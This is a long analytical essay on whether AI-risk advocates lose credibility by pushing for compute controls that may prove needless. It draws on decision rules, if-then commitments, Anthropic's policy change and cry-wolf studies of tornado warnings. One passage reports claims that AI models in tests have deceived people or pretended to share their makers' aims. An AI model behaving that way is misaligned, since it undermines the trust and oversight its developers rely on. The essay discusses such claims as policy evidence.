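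Insurers can estimate the odds of a house fire from past fires, but there are no comparable records of civilisations losing control of AI. Estimates of that risk range from almost zero to near certainty. A reader of *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* compares this to a village with many boys, each shouting a different percentage. A government accused of overreacting therefore couldn't use records from the time to prove its controls were justified, because they would show no single set of odds.

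An article in Lawfare argues that governments should regulate AI even though the costs and benefits are too uncertain to quantify. Because of that uncertainty, and because most AI experts, it says, see a substantial risk of catastrophe, it favours a maximin rule, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. But maximin ignores how likely each outcome is, and it gives no clear answer when both choices could end terribly. Carlsmith, for example, worries that badly designed restraint could help an authoritarian state gain permanent dominance. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander mocks the opposite mistake, which is to reason that AI will be fine because nobody can predict what it will do. Uncertainty doesn't settle the matter for either side, so somebody still has to estimate the odds and defend that estimate.

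Compute controls may also fail. They are more like Philadelphia's brick walls than a fire insurance policy, since they are useful only if they work, and they could stop working as algorithms improve. Carlsmith calculates that if the leading developers paused, a rogue developer with a hundredth of their compute could catch up in about four and a half years at recent rates of progress. He expects progress to slow during a pause, so catching up would take longer. The controls might also create moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, if governments trusted them too much and neglected other safeguards.

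These doubts matter when reading economists' estimates of how large a premium would be justified. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites a finding by Jones that it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that even at odds of about 1%, which it attributes to the AI scientist Yann LeCun, a planner acting for society's good would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk. But that estimate is for eliminating the risk entirely, and a compute control that removed a fifth of the danger would be worth far less.

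### Unfair blame still does damage

Suppose the advocates estimated the risk carefully, stated it honestly and asked for a sensible control, but the harm doesn't occur and people stop listening to them. The insurance argument shows that those people are being unfair, but it doesn't restore the advocates' influence. A reader of Grace's essay agrees that if people overreact to warnings that come to nothing, saving credibility for when it is most needed is a valid reason to keep quiet about some risks. But the reader thinks it is better to criticise the overreaction and try to change it.

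Roulston and Smith calculate how much an audience's intolerance of false alarms should change a forecaster's behaviour. In their simplest model, the chance that people respond equals the probability at which the forecaster starts issuing warnings, so it is 10% for a forecaster who warns at 10% and 100% for one who waits for certainty. If every forecast probability is equally common and responding costs very little compared with the loss, the best threshold is about 58%. For the village in the fable, their formula gives a threshold of 59%, compared with 10% under the simple rule. Britain's Met Office was using a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, which would look much too high under the ordinary calculation.

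Raising the threshold for warnings helps little when confident forecasts are rare and the audience is very intolerant of false alarms. It then cuts expected losses by less than 5%, because people respond only to near certainty, which forecasters hardly ever have. AI is probably closer to this case than to the earlier one, which seemed to favor waiting until disaster is more likely than not. An advocate who saved every warning for near certainty might never reach it in time to act. Roulston and Smith add that forecasters who report probabilities should report their best estimates and leave the decision to others. Advocates who followed this advice would never shade their odds to protect their reputations, but they would still have to decide which controls to campaign for.

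### Putting a price on lost credibility

For that decision, advocates can count lost credibility as one more cost. They have reason to push for a control if

*p* · *e* · *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) · *k* · *V*.

On the left, *p* is the chance that the danger arrives while the control is in force, *L* is the harm it would do without the control, and *e* is the share of that harm the control would avert. On the right, *C* is the cost of the control, including any benefits it delays. *V* is the value of the warnings that advocates could give later if people still trusted them, and *k* is the share of that value they would lose if the control came to look needless. They suffer this loss only if the danger doesn't arrive, so the rule multiplies it by 1 − *p*.

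As an invented example, let *p* be 0.05, *e* 0.2, *L* 1,000, *C* 4 and *V* 50. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 10. If a needless control would destroy a tenth of the advocates' credibility (*k* = 0.1), the total cost is 4 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 50 = 8.75, and they should push for the control. If it would destroy three-tenths, the cost is 18.25, and they should not. The benefit equals the cost when *k* is about 0.13.

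The result also depends on the other guesses. If the control averted only a tenth of the harm, the benefit would fall to 5, and losing just over 2% of the advocates' credibility would be enough to make the control not worth pushing for. If the danger had a 10% chance of arriving, the control would be worth pushing for unless they lost more than about 36% of their credibility. Two people could therefore agree about how audiences punish false alarms and still disagree about a control because one thinks it would hardly work.

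The rule also assumes that pushing for a control gets it adopted. With an even chance of success, the expected benefit in the example falls to 5 and the expected cost of the control to 2. If the campaign lost the advocates a tenth of their credibility whether or not it succeeded, the total cost would be 6.75, which exceeds the benefit, so the campaign would no longer be worthwhile. A failed campaign may do less harm than that, because the control never takes effect. But opponents may blame advocates for controls that officials wanted anyway, as Nvidia did with the AI Diffusion Rule. Advocates would suffer that damage even if they didn't campaign, so *k* should include only the extra blame that campaigning brings.

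### Where later warnings would be worth most

The rule uses a single value for *V*, but the value of a later warning depends on why the danger didn't arrive. If alignment turned out to be permanently easy, further warnings about losing control of AI would be worth very little, so lost credibility would hardly matter. Credibility is much more valuable if the danger is only delayed, or if a different one appears, such as the misuse of a small biological model. The table splits the earlier example into these possibilities, again with invented numbers.

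| What happens | Chance | Value of later warnings | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger arrives under the control | 0.05 | not counted | not counted |
| Alignment is easy for good | 0.60 | 5 | 3 |
| The danger arrives later | 0.25 | 150 | 37.5 |
| A different danger appears | 0.10 | 70 | 7 |

The last column adds up to 47.5, the same as 0.95 × 50 in the first calculation. Nearly four-fifths of it comes from the possibility of a delayed danger, which has only a one-in-four chance. Advocates who think the danger will come soon or not at all should therefore worry much less about their credibility. If the chance of a delayed danger were 0.05 and the chance that alignment is easy were 0.80, the total would fall to 18.5. The control would then be worth pushing for even if the advocates lost three-tenths of their credibility as a result.

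A quiet decade would look much the same to audiences whether alignment was easy or the danger was late, so advocates might lose as much trust in the second case as in the first. But in the second case, the controls might also have a benefit that the rule leaves out, because tracking devices or meters already built into chips could still be useful when the danger came, provided that governments hadn't scrapped them.

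### Being blamed for saying nothing

Keeping quiet can also damage credibility. If advocates thought a disaster was possible but said nothing for fear of looking foolish, and the disaster then happened, people would want to know why they hadn't spoken up. Grace suspects that some people who see real risks from AI already keep quiet because a false alarm might use up the movement's credibility. If audiences found out, they might wonder what else the advocates were holding back.

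To include this, add *p* · *m* · *W* to the left side of the rule, where *W* is the value of the advocates' warnings after a disaster and *m* is the share of that value they would lose if they had stayed silent. *W* could be large, since governments may be more willing to act after a disaster than at any other time. With invented values of 200 for *W* and 0.5 for *m*, the extra term is 0.05 × 0.5 × 200 = 5. The control in the original example would then be worth pushing for as long as the advocates lost less than about 23% of their credibility, up from 13%.

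At odds of 5%, though, a false alarm is 19 times as likely as a disaster that exposes the advocates' silence, so the blame for silence has to be much heavier to matter as much as the blame for a false alarm. Advocates also can't be blamed if the disaster leaves no one alive to blame them. The blame would probably fall hardest on those whose job was to speak up, such as government advisers and safety staff at AI companies. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had warned about its seals in cold weather, but NASA launched anyway. Had the engineers said nothing, they would probably have shared the blame with the managers. Advocates can protect themselves from some of the blame by stating the odds in public, even if they decide that a particular control is too burdensome to campaign for.

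## The view that the design of the controls decides the cost

Advocates who are considering a campaign for a compute control must estimate how much of a burden it would impose and how much credibility they would lose if it came to look needless. Some people argue that advocates largely determine both when they choose which control to ask for. The same fear may lead them to propose a ban on large training runs or a form that developers file before starting one, but only the ban would give companies reason to complain for ten years. On this view, advocates should ask for controls that they could still defend if the danger never came.

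### Duties that produce information

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that ignorance about AI's risks can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is also a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these rules produce the missing knowledge.

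Its example is a compute threshold above which developers must register a model with the government. If the threshold is badly placed, some companies will do more paperwork than regulators intended, a harm the paper calls "practically negligible". Registration is one of fifteen measures it recommends. Others would have developers report serious incidents, document how much computing power they use and where, and say whether they have a procedure for shutting down a system.

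A needless registration rule hurts few people, so few have a reason to bring it up when advocates next ask for something. Five years of filings with nothing alarming in them would also be evidence that alignment is easier than feared, so the advocates who had asked for the filings could say that the rule had served its purpose.

Companies would have to be candid in the filings, though. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice to companies not to put safety worries in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. They want regulators to see the full documents, the public to see redacted versions, and courts to be able to compare a company's records with those of its rivals.

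Casper and colleagues respond to the complaint that fifteen measures would be a heavy burden by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to carry out the most demanding ones. They also address the complaint that reporting duties lead to stricter rules. If this happens, they argue, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers. That is a fair answer to someone who trusts policymakers to read the evidence well, but a company that doesn't trust them still has reason to oppose even the first reporting requirement.

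### A threshold that only starts a test

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends a two-stage system. Developers test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur build a bioweapon, and regulators restrict only the models that turn out to have them. The article suggests a threshold between the compute used for GPT-4 and that expected for GPT-5. If GPT-5 and its rivals proved harmless, regulators would raise the threshold and wait for the next generation.

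An advocate of this system claims only that the largest models are worth testing. If a model passes, the restrictions never start, so a false alarm leads to one round of tests instead of years of lost sales. Only a handful of large companies pay for the tests. Transformer points out that dropping thresholds and measuring danger directly, as some critics want, would require testing every new model, which could ruin startups.

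Heim and Koessler's general principle for such systems is that a cruder measure of risk should trigger a lighter duty. They compare compute thresholds to the first step in the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological assessments, where the agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The agency studies the site thoroughly only if it does. It is normal for a site to fail the quick check and pass the thorough one. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a provider that shows its model poses no systemic risk can drop the precautions it took in the meantime.

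The system depends on accurate tests. Heim and Koessler warn that proving a model lacks an ability is hard, because a small change in the wording of a prompt can change the result. An advocate who relied on the tests might avoid blame for a false alarm but later be blamed for a danger the tests missed.

### Promises that wait for a sign of danger

An if-then commitment is a promise, made in advance, to apply a costly safeguard if a stated sign of danger appears. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) works through an example about chemical and biological weapons. The sign, which he calls a tripwire, is an AI model that could guide a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, who would have a better than 10% chance of success with the model's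 help. If a model reaches the tripwire, its developer may release it only where determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. If the developer can't do this, it must not release or even keep the model. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he later proposed six abilities that might deserve advance commitments.

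Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, presents if-then commitments as a compromise. People who expect the danger soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who expect it late or never can expect little more than testing. Some critics of early regulation have asked for much the same thing. Transformer notes that a group calling for "evidence-based" AI policy wanted a blueprint matching possible conditions, such as specific model capabilities, to policy responses.

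A conditional commitment protects credibility because it contains no date. "If a model can do this, its maker must do that" would still hold if no model could do it for ten years. But someone has to decide when the condition is met, and the ideal experiment, in which novices try to make and release a real weapon, is out of the question. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may not have reached it. Karnofsky therefore suggests starting safeguards early, when test results suggest that the ability is near. This buffer brings back some of the false alarms that the commitment was meant to avoid.

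The signs can also appear without anyone acting on them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that people writing commitments in 2020 would have promised to halt development if AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its makers' aims. It says that models have now done or nearly done everything on its list, and that companies should therefore pause. A company could reply that nobody made those promises and that such behaviour in a test doesn't amount to danger. Without an agreed standard and someone outside the company to apply it, both sides can claim to be following the evidence.

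### What happened when Anthropic loosened its promise

Anthropic adopted one of the first policies of this type in 2023. It set out capability levels, the safeguards each level required, and a commitment to pause if necessary, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. The reason given in the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, is that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

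Much of the anger came from people who wanted stricter safety measures. One critic, commenting on Karnofsky's defence of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose reaction appears in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. He asked people to note that he had been right to call it empty, and a reader asked where he had said so beforehand.

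Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the commitments, had pushed for the change. According to the blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky now thinks making specific commitments was a mistake. He denies that the original plan depended on a company pausing alone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he says he had hoped that company policies would become a minimum standard for regulation if political will was strong, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. His 2024 paper had also suggested an escape clause that would release a company from its promise if a rival that hadn't made one was about to overtake it. The critics complained that the employees they spoke to had mentioned no such condition.

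Anthropic loosened its promise because of competition, so the episode can't show how people would treat a precaution that lapsed because the danger never came. It does show that the backers of a conditional promise, unlike people who only give a warning, can lose trust years before anyone knows whether the danger was real. The people who stop trusting them may be their own allies. Anthropic would have left less room for the accusation if it had stated the escape clause as prominently as the promise.

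### Brakes that are built and left off

A trigger is useful only if the response can follow quickly, but by Ansari's estimates, putting meters on chips would take at least five and a half years. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, it would grow about 2,000-fold in that time, more than any reasonable buffer could cover.

The proposed answer is to build meters into chips but leave them switched off until a government activates them under rules agreed beforehand. Developers would lose no training runs in the meantime. If the danger never came, advocates could compare the meters to a fire escape that nobody had needed. They would still have to explain the cost of designing the hardware, and chip buyers might not believe that a device able to stop their machines would stay off. Dormant hardware therefore protects advocates' credibility less well than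 a dormant law, which costs almost nothing until someone uses it.

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) applies the idea to diplomacy. It proposes that countries agree on a framework now and halt dangerous development only when AI comes too close to escaping control. It argues that one breakthrough could produce AGI after a few months of training, leaving no time to start negotiating. A later review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), also recommends a conditional treaty.

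One reader summed up the plan as racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop there. Another objected that it promised a solution but left national AI safety institutes to decide how close was too close. Delegating that decision would let the trigger change as knowledge improved. But governments would sign without knowing what they had agreed to stop, and any of them could dispute the institutes' judgement when the time came to act on it.

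### Rules that lapse, and a date for thinking again

Regulators can also plan to narrow a rule over time. Heim and Koessler expect a precautionary threshold to rise as regulators learn which models are harmless, much as biologists relaxed their early rules on recombinant DNA. A law can let the regulator change the threshold, or tie it to a changing figure such as a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. Raising the threshold then looks routine and doesn't require anyone to admit a mistake.

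A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, so opponents of a needless rule can wait for it to expire. Otherwise they have to campaign for repeal, and they will probably do so by ridiculing the people who asked for the rule. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a federal testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and end it after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

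The bill's threshold is much less flexible, because any new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress. Heim and Koessler think regulators should check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs changing. At fourfold annual growth, the largest runs would become about 16,000 times larger over the seven years.

If the danger is real but slow to arrive, a sunset clause may also end the rule just before it is needed. The rule's backers would have to ask for renewal after several years in which nothing happened, and each renewal would use up favours that a permanent rule would not. A rule may not even last until its review. A new president revoked the 2023 federal reporting duty after fifteen months.

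Advocates can set a review date for themselves as well. In mid-2025 a member of the AI safety community proposed that if the world looked much the same at the start of 2028, the community should stop and reconsider its focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls too far. He supported the current campaigns but thought that frightening people for decades would exhaust them. He also suspected that some of the fear had psychological causes with little connection to AI. He wanted the check agreed in advance because people could otherwise explain a failed forecast by saying that publishing it had changed the outcome.

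Most of the objections were about the date. One reader said people with fairly short timelines mostly expected the critical period between about 2032 and 2037, and about 80% of recorded forecasts gave no reason to expect disaster by 2028. The proposer admitted he hadn't known this. Another reader suggested 2032 or 2034, because he expected growth in training compute to slow around 2030. But he wasn't sure a fixed date would add much, since he thought people should revise their views as evidence comes in.

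He is probably right about the people making the forecasts. But outsiders can't see an advocate's private estimates change, and to them a forecast that is pushed back two years looks like an excuse. Setting a public date would help, but only if a good part of the forecast's probability fell before that date. The advocate should also state what would count as quiet and what they would then do, such as support a higher threshold.

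### One threshold written two ways

Suppose Congress sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for training runs. In one version of the law, a developer needs a licence before starting a run above the threshold. In the other, the developer must report the run and its safety tests, and this requirement ends after five years unless Congress renews it. Over those five years, companies plan 42 such runs and nothing terrible happens. Under the licensing version, officials refuse two runs and take three months to approve each of the other 40, a total of ten years of waiting.

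| After five quiet years | Licence | Reporting duty with a sunset |
|---|---|---|
| Who can show a loss | Two refused developers, forty delayed ones and their customers | Staff who filled in the forms |
| What critics could say | Officials blocked useful products because of a danger that never came | The forms were pointless and put trade secrets at risk |
| What backers could show | Approvals and two refusals that nobody can prove were right | Records of 42 runs and their safety tests |
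| What happens next | The licence stays until opponents win a repeal | The duty lapses unless someone makes a case for it |

Critics of either version could add that the threshold was out of date and now covered many small developers. Backers could answer that, if algorithms had kept improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, 10^26 FLOP would by then train a model as capable as one that needed 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP at the start. But if models that capable had proved harmless, this would also be a good argument for raising the threshold.

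The earlier rule, with the same invented values, gives the share of the harm each version would have to avert to be worth pushing for. Suppose the licence is like the control that would lose advocates 30% of their credibility, at a total cost of 18.25. It would have to avert about 37% of the harm. If the reporting duty would lose them 2% of their credibility and costs 0.2 apart from that, its total cost is 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 50 = 1.15. It would have to avert only 2.3% of the harm.

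The duty may not avert even 2.3% of the harm, because a report prevents nothing until somebody acts on it. Suppose the reports have a 30% chance of revealing the danger, the government then has a 20% chance of acting in time, and acting halves the harm. The duty averts 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 3% of the expected harm, which makes it just worth pushing for. If the chance of timely action is 10%, it averts 1.5%, which is too little. A light duty is therefore worth pushing for only if a stronger response is ready to follow the reports.

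The Hawley-Blumenthal bill falls between the two versions. Before releasing a system, developers would have to take part in the testing programme and hand over what officials asked for, including the model itself. Those who broke this rule would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no passing score, yet Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model could not go on sale until it met "required safety criteria". After five uneventful years, critics might well remember the bill as a licensing requirement.

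### Whether light rules spend the will for strong ones

That confusion is one reason to doubt that a light design offers much protection. Opponents could also point to the bill's testing programme, which would have to draft options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". That would help them argue that reporting duties lead to state control. They could use the bill's supporters against it too. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomed it as an exciting step towards preventing existential risk, and Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI. Still, critics can attack a light rule as fiercely as a heavy one and do less damage, because they have fewer harmed companies to call as witnesses before a committee.

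Some advocates worry more that a weak rule will pass and reduce support for stronger ones. Legislators who have passed a reporting duty may feel that they have dealt with AI. Or they may find the next step easier, through what psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request are sometimes more willing to agree to a larger one. Beaman and colleagues pooled fifteen years of research on the effect in 1983 and found mixed results, some of them in the opposite direction. One supporter of an international ban on superintelligence looked for evidence about regulation and found that some weak rules had led to strong ones and others hadn't. He still backs weak rules when they don't compete with a stronger bill, partly because a ban would need the monitoring they create. He admits that asking for both may confuse a few listeners.

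During the argument over Anthropic's policy, people again debated what advocates should have asked for in 2023. One critic in the discussion of Karnofsky's post had wanted them to tell governments that AI was already moving too fast and to seek direct limits on training compute. Instead, he estimated, about 60% of the field's talent and money went into tests and conditional commitments, in which politicians then showed even less interest. Others disputed his estimate. Someone who had disagreed with him in 2023 conceded that the critic's view of such policies had held up better than his own.

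Karnofsky drew the opposite lesson. He agreed that there was much less political will than he had hoped, but he had seen almost no support for limiting the size of training runs and rather more for reporting requirements triggered by compute. He feared that "overreaching" could be damaging. Another critic replied that political will depends partly on what AI companies tell the public, and that Anthropic should say loudly that a pause is possible and desirable. Neither side can show what would have happened if advocates had asked for something else.

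The same disagreement affects how confidently advocates should speak. Careful odds are easier to defend if a decade passes without a disaster, but they may not persuade anyone to act before then. Casper and colleagues quote members of Congress who opposed a California AI safety bill because there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. They also quote two Princeton researchers who call estimates of AGI risk meaningless. To such listeners, an advocate who says "perhaps one in ten" has conceded the argument. Some advocates therefore stress early dates, since a danger that is close requires action now. Others reply that frightening dates spread for reasons unrelated to strategy, and that many people will remember them as confident predictions.

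If-then commitments partly avoid this problem, because an advocate can be certain about the condition and unsure about the date. Advocates don't need a forecast to say that a company must not sell a model that can guide a terrorist through making a plague. Politicians may find that easy to support for the wrong reason: they don't have to do anything about it this year. Advocates will find it harder to make this case for the hardware, because someone has to pay for it before any model has met the condition.

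## Do false alarms weaken the response to later warnings?

In the earlier invented example, advocates had reason to push for a compute control only if a needless one would reduce their credibility by less than about 13%. Nobody has measured that loss for warnings about AI. Most research on false alarms is about weather warnings, which prove right or wrong often enough for comparison, and its results conflict.

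Researchers look for a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to a warning because earlier ones were false alarms. Two measures of how well a warning system works are the false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that are false alarms, and the probability of detection, which is the share of events that forecasters warned about. Forecasters who warn even when an event is less likely will warn of more of the events that happen, but they will also raise more false alarms. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019).

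### False alarms in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did much of the early experimental work. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), he began with simple threats, then varied the pacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat, and people's chances to protect themselves. He found strong and reliable effects, and he thought that a few false alarms could leave people defenceless against the next danger. He also tested whether explaining the cause of a false alarm would restore credibility.

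Later experiments gave people a decision with money at stake. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each winter night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty. Because salting cost a fifth as much as the penalty, it was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Participants saw a temperature forecast, and most also saw a computer's advice on whether to salt.

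The participants were psychology students at the University of Washington who could win a few dollars. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the experiment in full and analyses 354 of them in nine groups. One group received no advice. The other eight received advice from a computer that recommended salt at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of freezing, and half of these groups also saw the chance of freezing. The table combines the groups that saw it with those that did not. The missed nights are calculated from LeClerc's counts of warnings and false alarms.

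| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Share of its warnings that were false alarms | Freezing nights it missed, out of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance score | Average expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 | $1,020 |

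A compliance score of 1.00 means that people's choices matched the advice no more often than those of people who never saw it. Participants who received the most false alarms trusted the computer least and made the most expensive decisions, a moderate cry-wolf effect. Following even this overcautious advice every night would have cost them less, an average of $962.50.

Fewer false alarms did not always help. The computer that warned only when the chance of freezing reached 40% received the highest trust rating, yet people followed its advice least. It missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Participants were right to overrule it, since following its advice every night would have cost $1,137.50. People can evidently say they trust a source while acting against its advice, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that measure only trust.

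Roulston and Smith suggested that forecasters facing an audience intolerant of false alarms should wait for higher odds before warning. LeClerc tested a small increase by comparing the 20% and 30% groups that saw advice without odds. He found no significant difference in trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. But the comparison included only 73 people, and the false alarm ratio differed by only four percentage points, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

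Showing people the odds made more difference. Across all four thresholds, it cut the average expected cost from $1,052 to $1,002 a night and raised the compliance score from 1.06 to 1.12. It helped even the participants who received the most false alarms. This suggests that advocates may protect their credibility better by stating the odds than by waiting a little longer to speak. But every group in the experiment received more false alarms than correct warnings, so the results don't show how people react when false alarms are rare.

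Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, ran a larger experiment with 2,000 people in Britain. Participants went through ten imaginary seasons, starting each with 500 points, worth £5. Anyone without protection would lose all their points in an extreme season. After seeing a forecast, participants named the most they would pay for protection. The computer picked one season at random to count for real money and drew a random price for protection. Anyone who had bid at least that price bought protection at that price, so nobody could gain by bidding more or less than they thought protection was worth.

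One group had an accurate forecaster. A second group's forecaster often put the chance of an extreme season at 60–85% when it was really 15–40%. Over the first nine seasons, false alarms occurred in 13% of the first group's seasons and 48% of the second's, giving false alarm ratios of about 25% and 58%. All groups then received accurate forecasts for the tenth season so that the researchers could compare their bids.

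When a warning came in that last season, people who had seen accurate forecasts bid 330 points on average, and those who had seen many false alarms bid 305. The 25-point drop is about 8% of the higher bid. It is also about 16% of the 160 points that a warning usually added, since people with accurate forecasts bid only 170 without one. The two percentages happen to lie on either side of the 13% in the invented example, but they give only a rough idea of scale. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues call the effect small, and participants still bid more when the stated odds were higher.

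The people who bid less also had good reason to, because their forecaster had been exaggerating. LeClerc's computer used odds based on real forecasts, and the groups differed only in how readily it warned them. His experiment is therefore closer to the case of an advocate who states fair odds and then sees a decade pass without a disaster, while the British experiment is a better guide to what might happen to an advocate who exaggerates the odds.

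### What missed events do

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues gave a third group a forecaster that was usually too optimistic. For this group, 47% of the first nine seasons were extreme but came without a warning. These people became more careful, bidding 202 points when no warning came in the tenth season, compared with 170 in the accurate group. They also bid more than the accurate group when warned, 349 compared with 330, although the researchers had expected them to distrust warnings too.

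This is more surprising because most of their warnings had been false. Out of every 100 seasons, they had about three correct warnings and 13 false alarms, a worse ratio than in the group whose forecaster exaggerated. But they had received few warnings of any kind, and the disasters that came without warning seem to have made a stronger impression. They also paid less attention to the stated odds when warned, so they were more likely to overspend on a low-probability warning.

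Misses had a similar effect in the road-salting game. Participants whose computer missed 11 freezing nights could have done better than its advice only by salting when it advised them not to. They stopped believing that advice, so they were more cautious.

Ripberger and colleagues (2015) surveyed Americans about tornado warnings. According to Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, people who thought the National Weather Service issued more false alarms trusted it less, as did people who thought it missed more tornadoes. People who trusted it less also responded less strongly to a hypothetical warning.

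If AI safety advocates kept quiet before a disaster, the public might therefore want more precautions but be less interested in the advocates' advice about which ones to take. This is some reason to count blame as a drawback of silence.

### What happens when real tornadoes come

The most worrying field evidence comes from tornado deaths. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, all else being equal, they did more harm in areas with higher false alarm ratios. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratios typically vary, was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more expected injuries. Calculating the ratios over different areas and periods gave consistent results.

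They estimated that a fall in the national ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4–11%. They also found that the harm from more false alarms was about equal to the benefit of earlier warnings. The Weather Service therefore could not expect to save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they did when they heard a warning, which casualty figures don't show. They completed 804 telephone interviews after 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010, all within a month of the event so that memories would be fresh. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. They estimated that the odds of acting were about 18% lower where the ratio was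 ten percentage points higher. The link was stronger for taking shelter.

Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result, with good reason. Only 11% of the people they tried to reach took part, and the sample overrepresented women, white people and people over 65. The interviews also covered only 17 places, one for each event. Some had been struck by violent tornadoes and others had no tornado, but the analysis did not adjust for storm severity. If the worst storms happened to strike places with fewer false alarms, people there might have sheltered because of what they could see outside.

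Lim and colleagues found no such link in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it received predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take action. The researchers concluded that fears of a complacent public might be "overblown".

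| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | What went with more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Area's actual ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties |
| Trainor and colleagues | County's actual ratio | Action reported after a recent event | Less action |
| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Action reported after a recent event | No clear difference |
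| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Trust and response to a hypothetical warning | Less trust and a weaker response |
| Lim and colleagues | County's actual ratio | Protective action, from surveys | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived ratio | Protective action, from surveys | More action |

### Why the field studies disagree

People know very little about the false alarm ratio where they live. Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to rate how often false alarms occurred, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. About 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of all warnings were false in most of the areas. Lim and colleagues also found that people overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and that their guesses were unrelated to the actual ratio in their county.

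A question about perceived false alarms may partly measure what people think of the forecaster. After controlling for other differences, Trainor and colleagues found that people's trust in local weather providers predicted how many false alarms they perceived, but their county's false alarm ratio did not. The link Ripberger and colleagues found could therefore run in either direction. People may lose trust because they notice false alarms, or they may remember more false alarms because they already distrust the Weather Service. Neither explanation accounts for why people in the southeastern surveys who perceived more false alarms took more action. Perhaps people who take warnings most seriously also follow them most closely, and so notice more false alarms.

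It is also unclear how a ratio that people don't notice could change what they do. They might forget the individual false alarms but keep a habit of waiting for confirmation. In Carnation, a town in Washington State that had a series of false evacuation alarms, a resident told Nautilus that if the siren sounded now, she would wait to find out if the danger was real. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else coming. In a tornado, a delay of a few minutes could be fatal, even for someone who would say in a survey that the warnings were reliable.

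Another explanation is that places with high false alarm ratios differ in other ways that make tornadoes more deadly, such as weaker housing or storms that are harder to see. Simmons and Sutter tried to hold other factors constant but could not assign false alarm ratios to counties at random. The experimenters could assign them at random and found an effect, so it is less likely that such differences entirely explain the field results.

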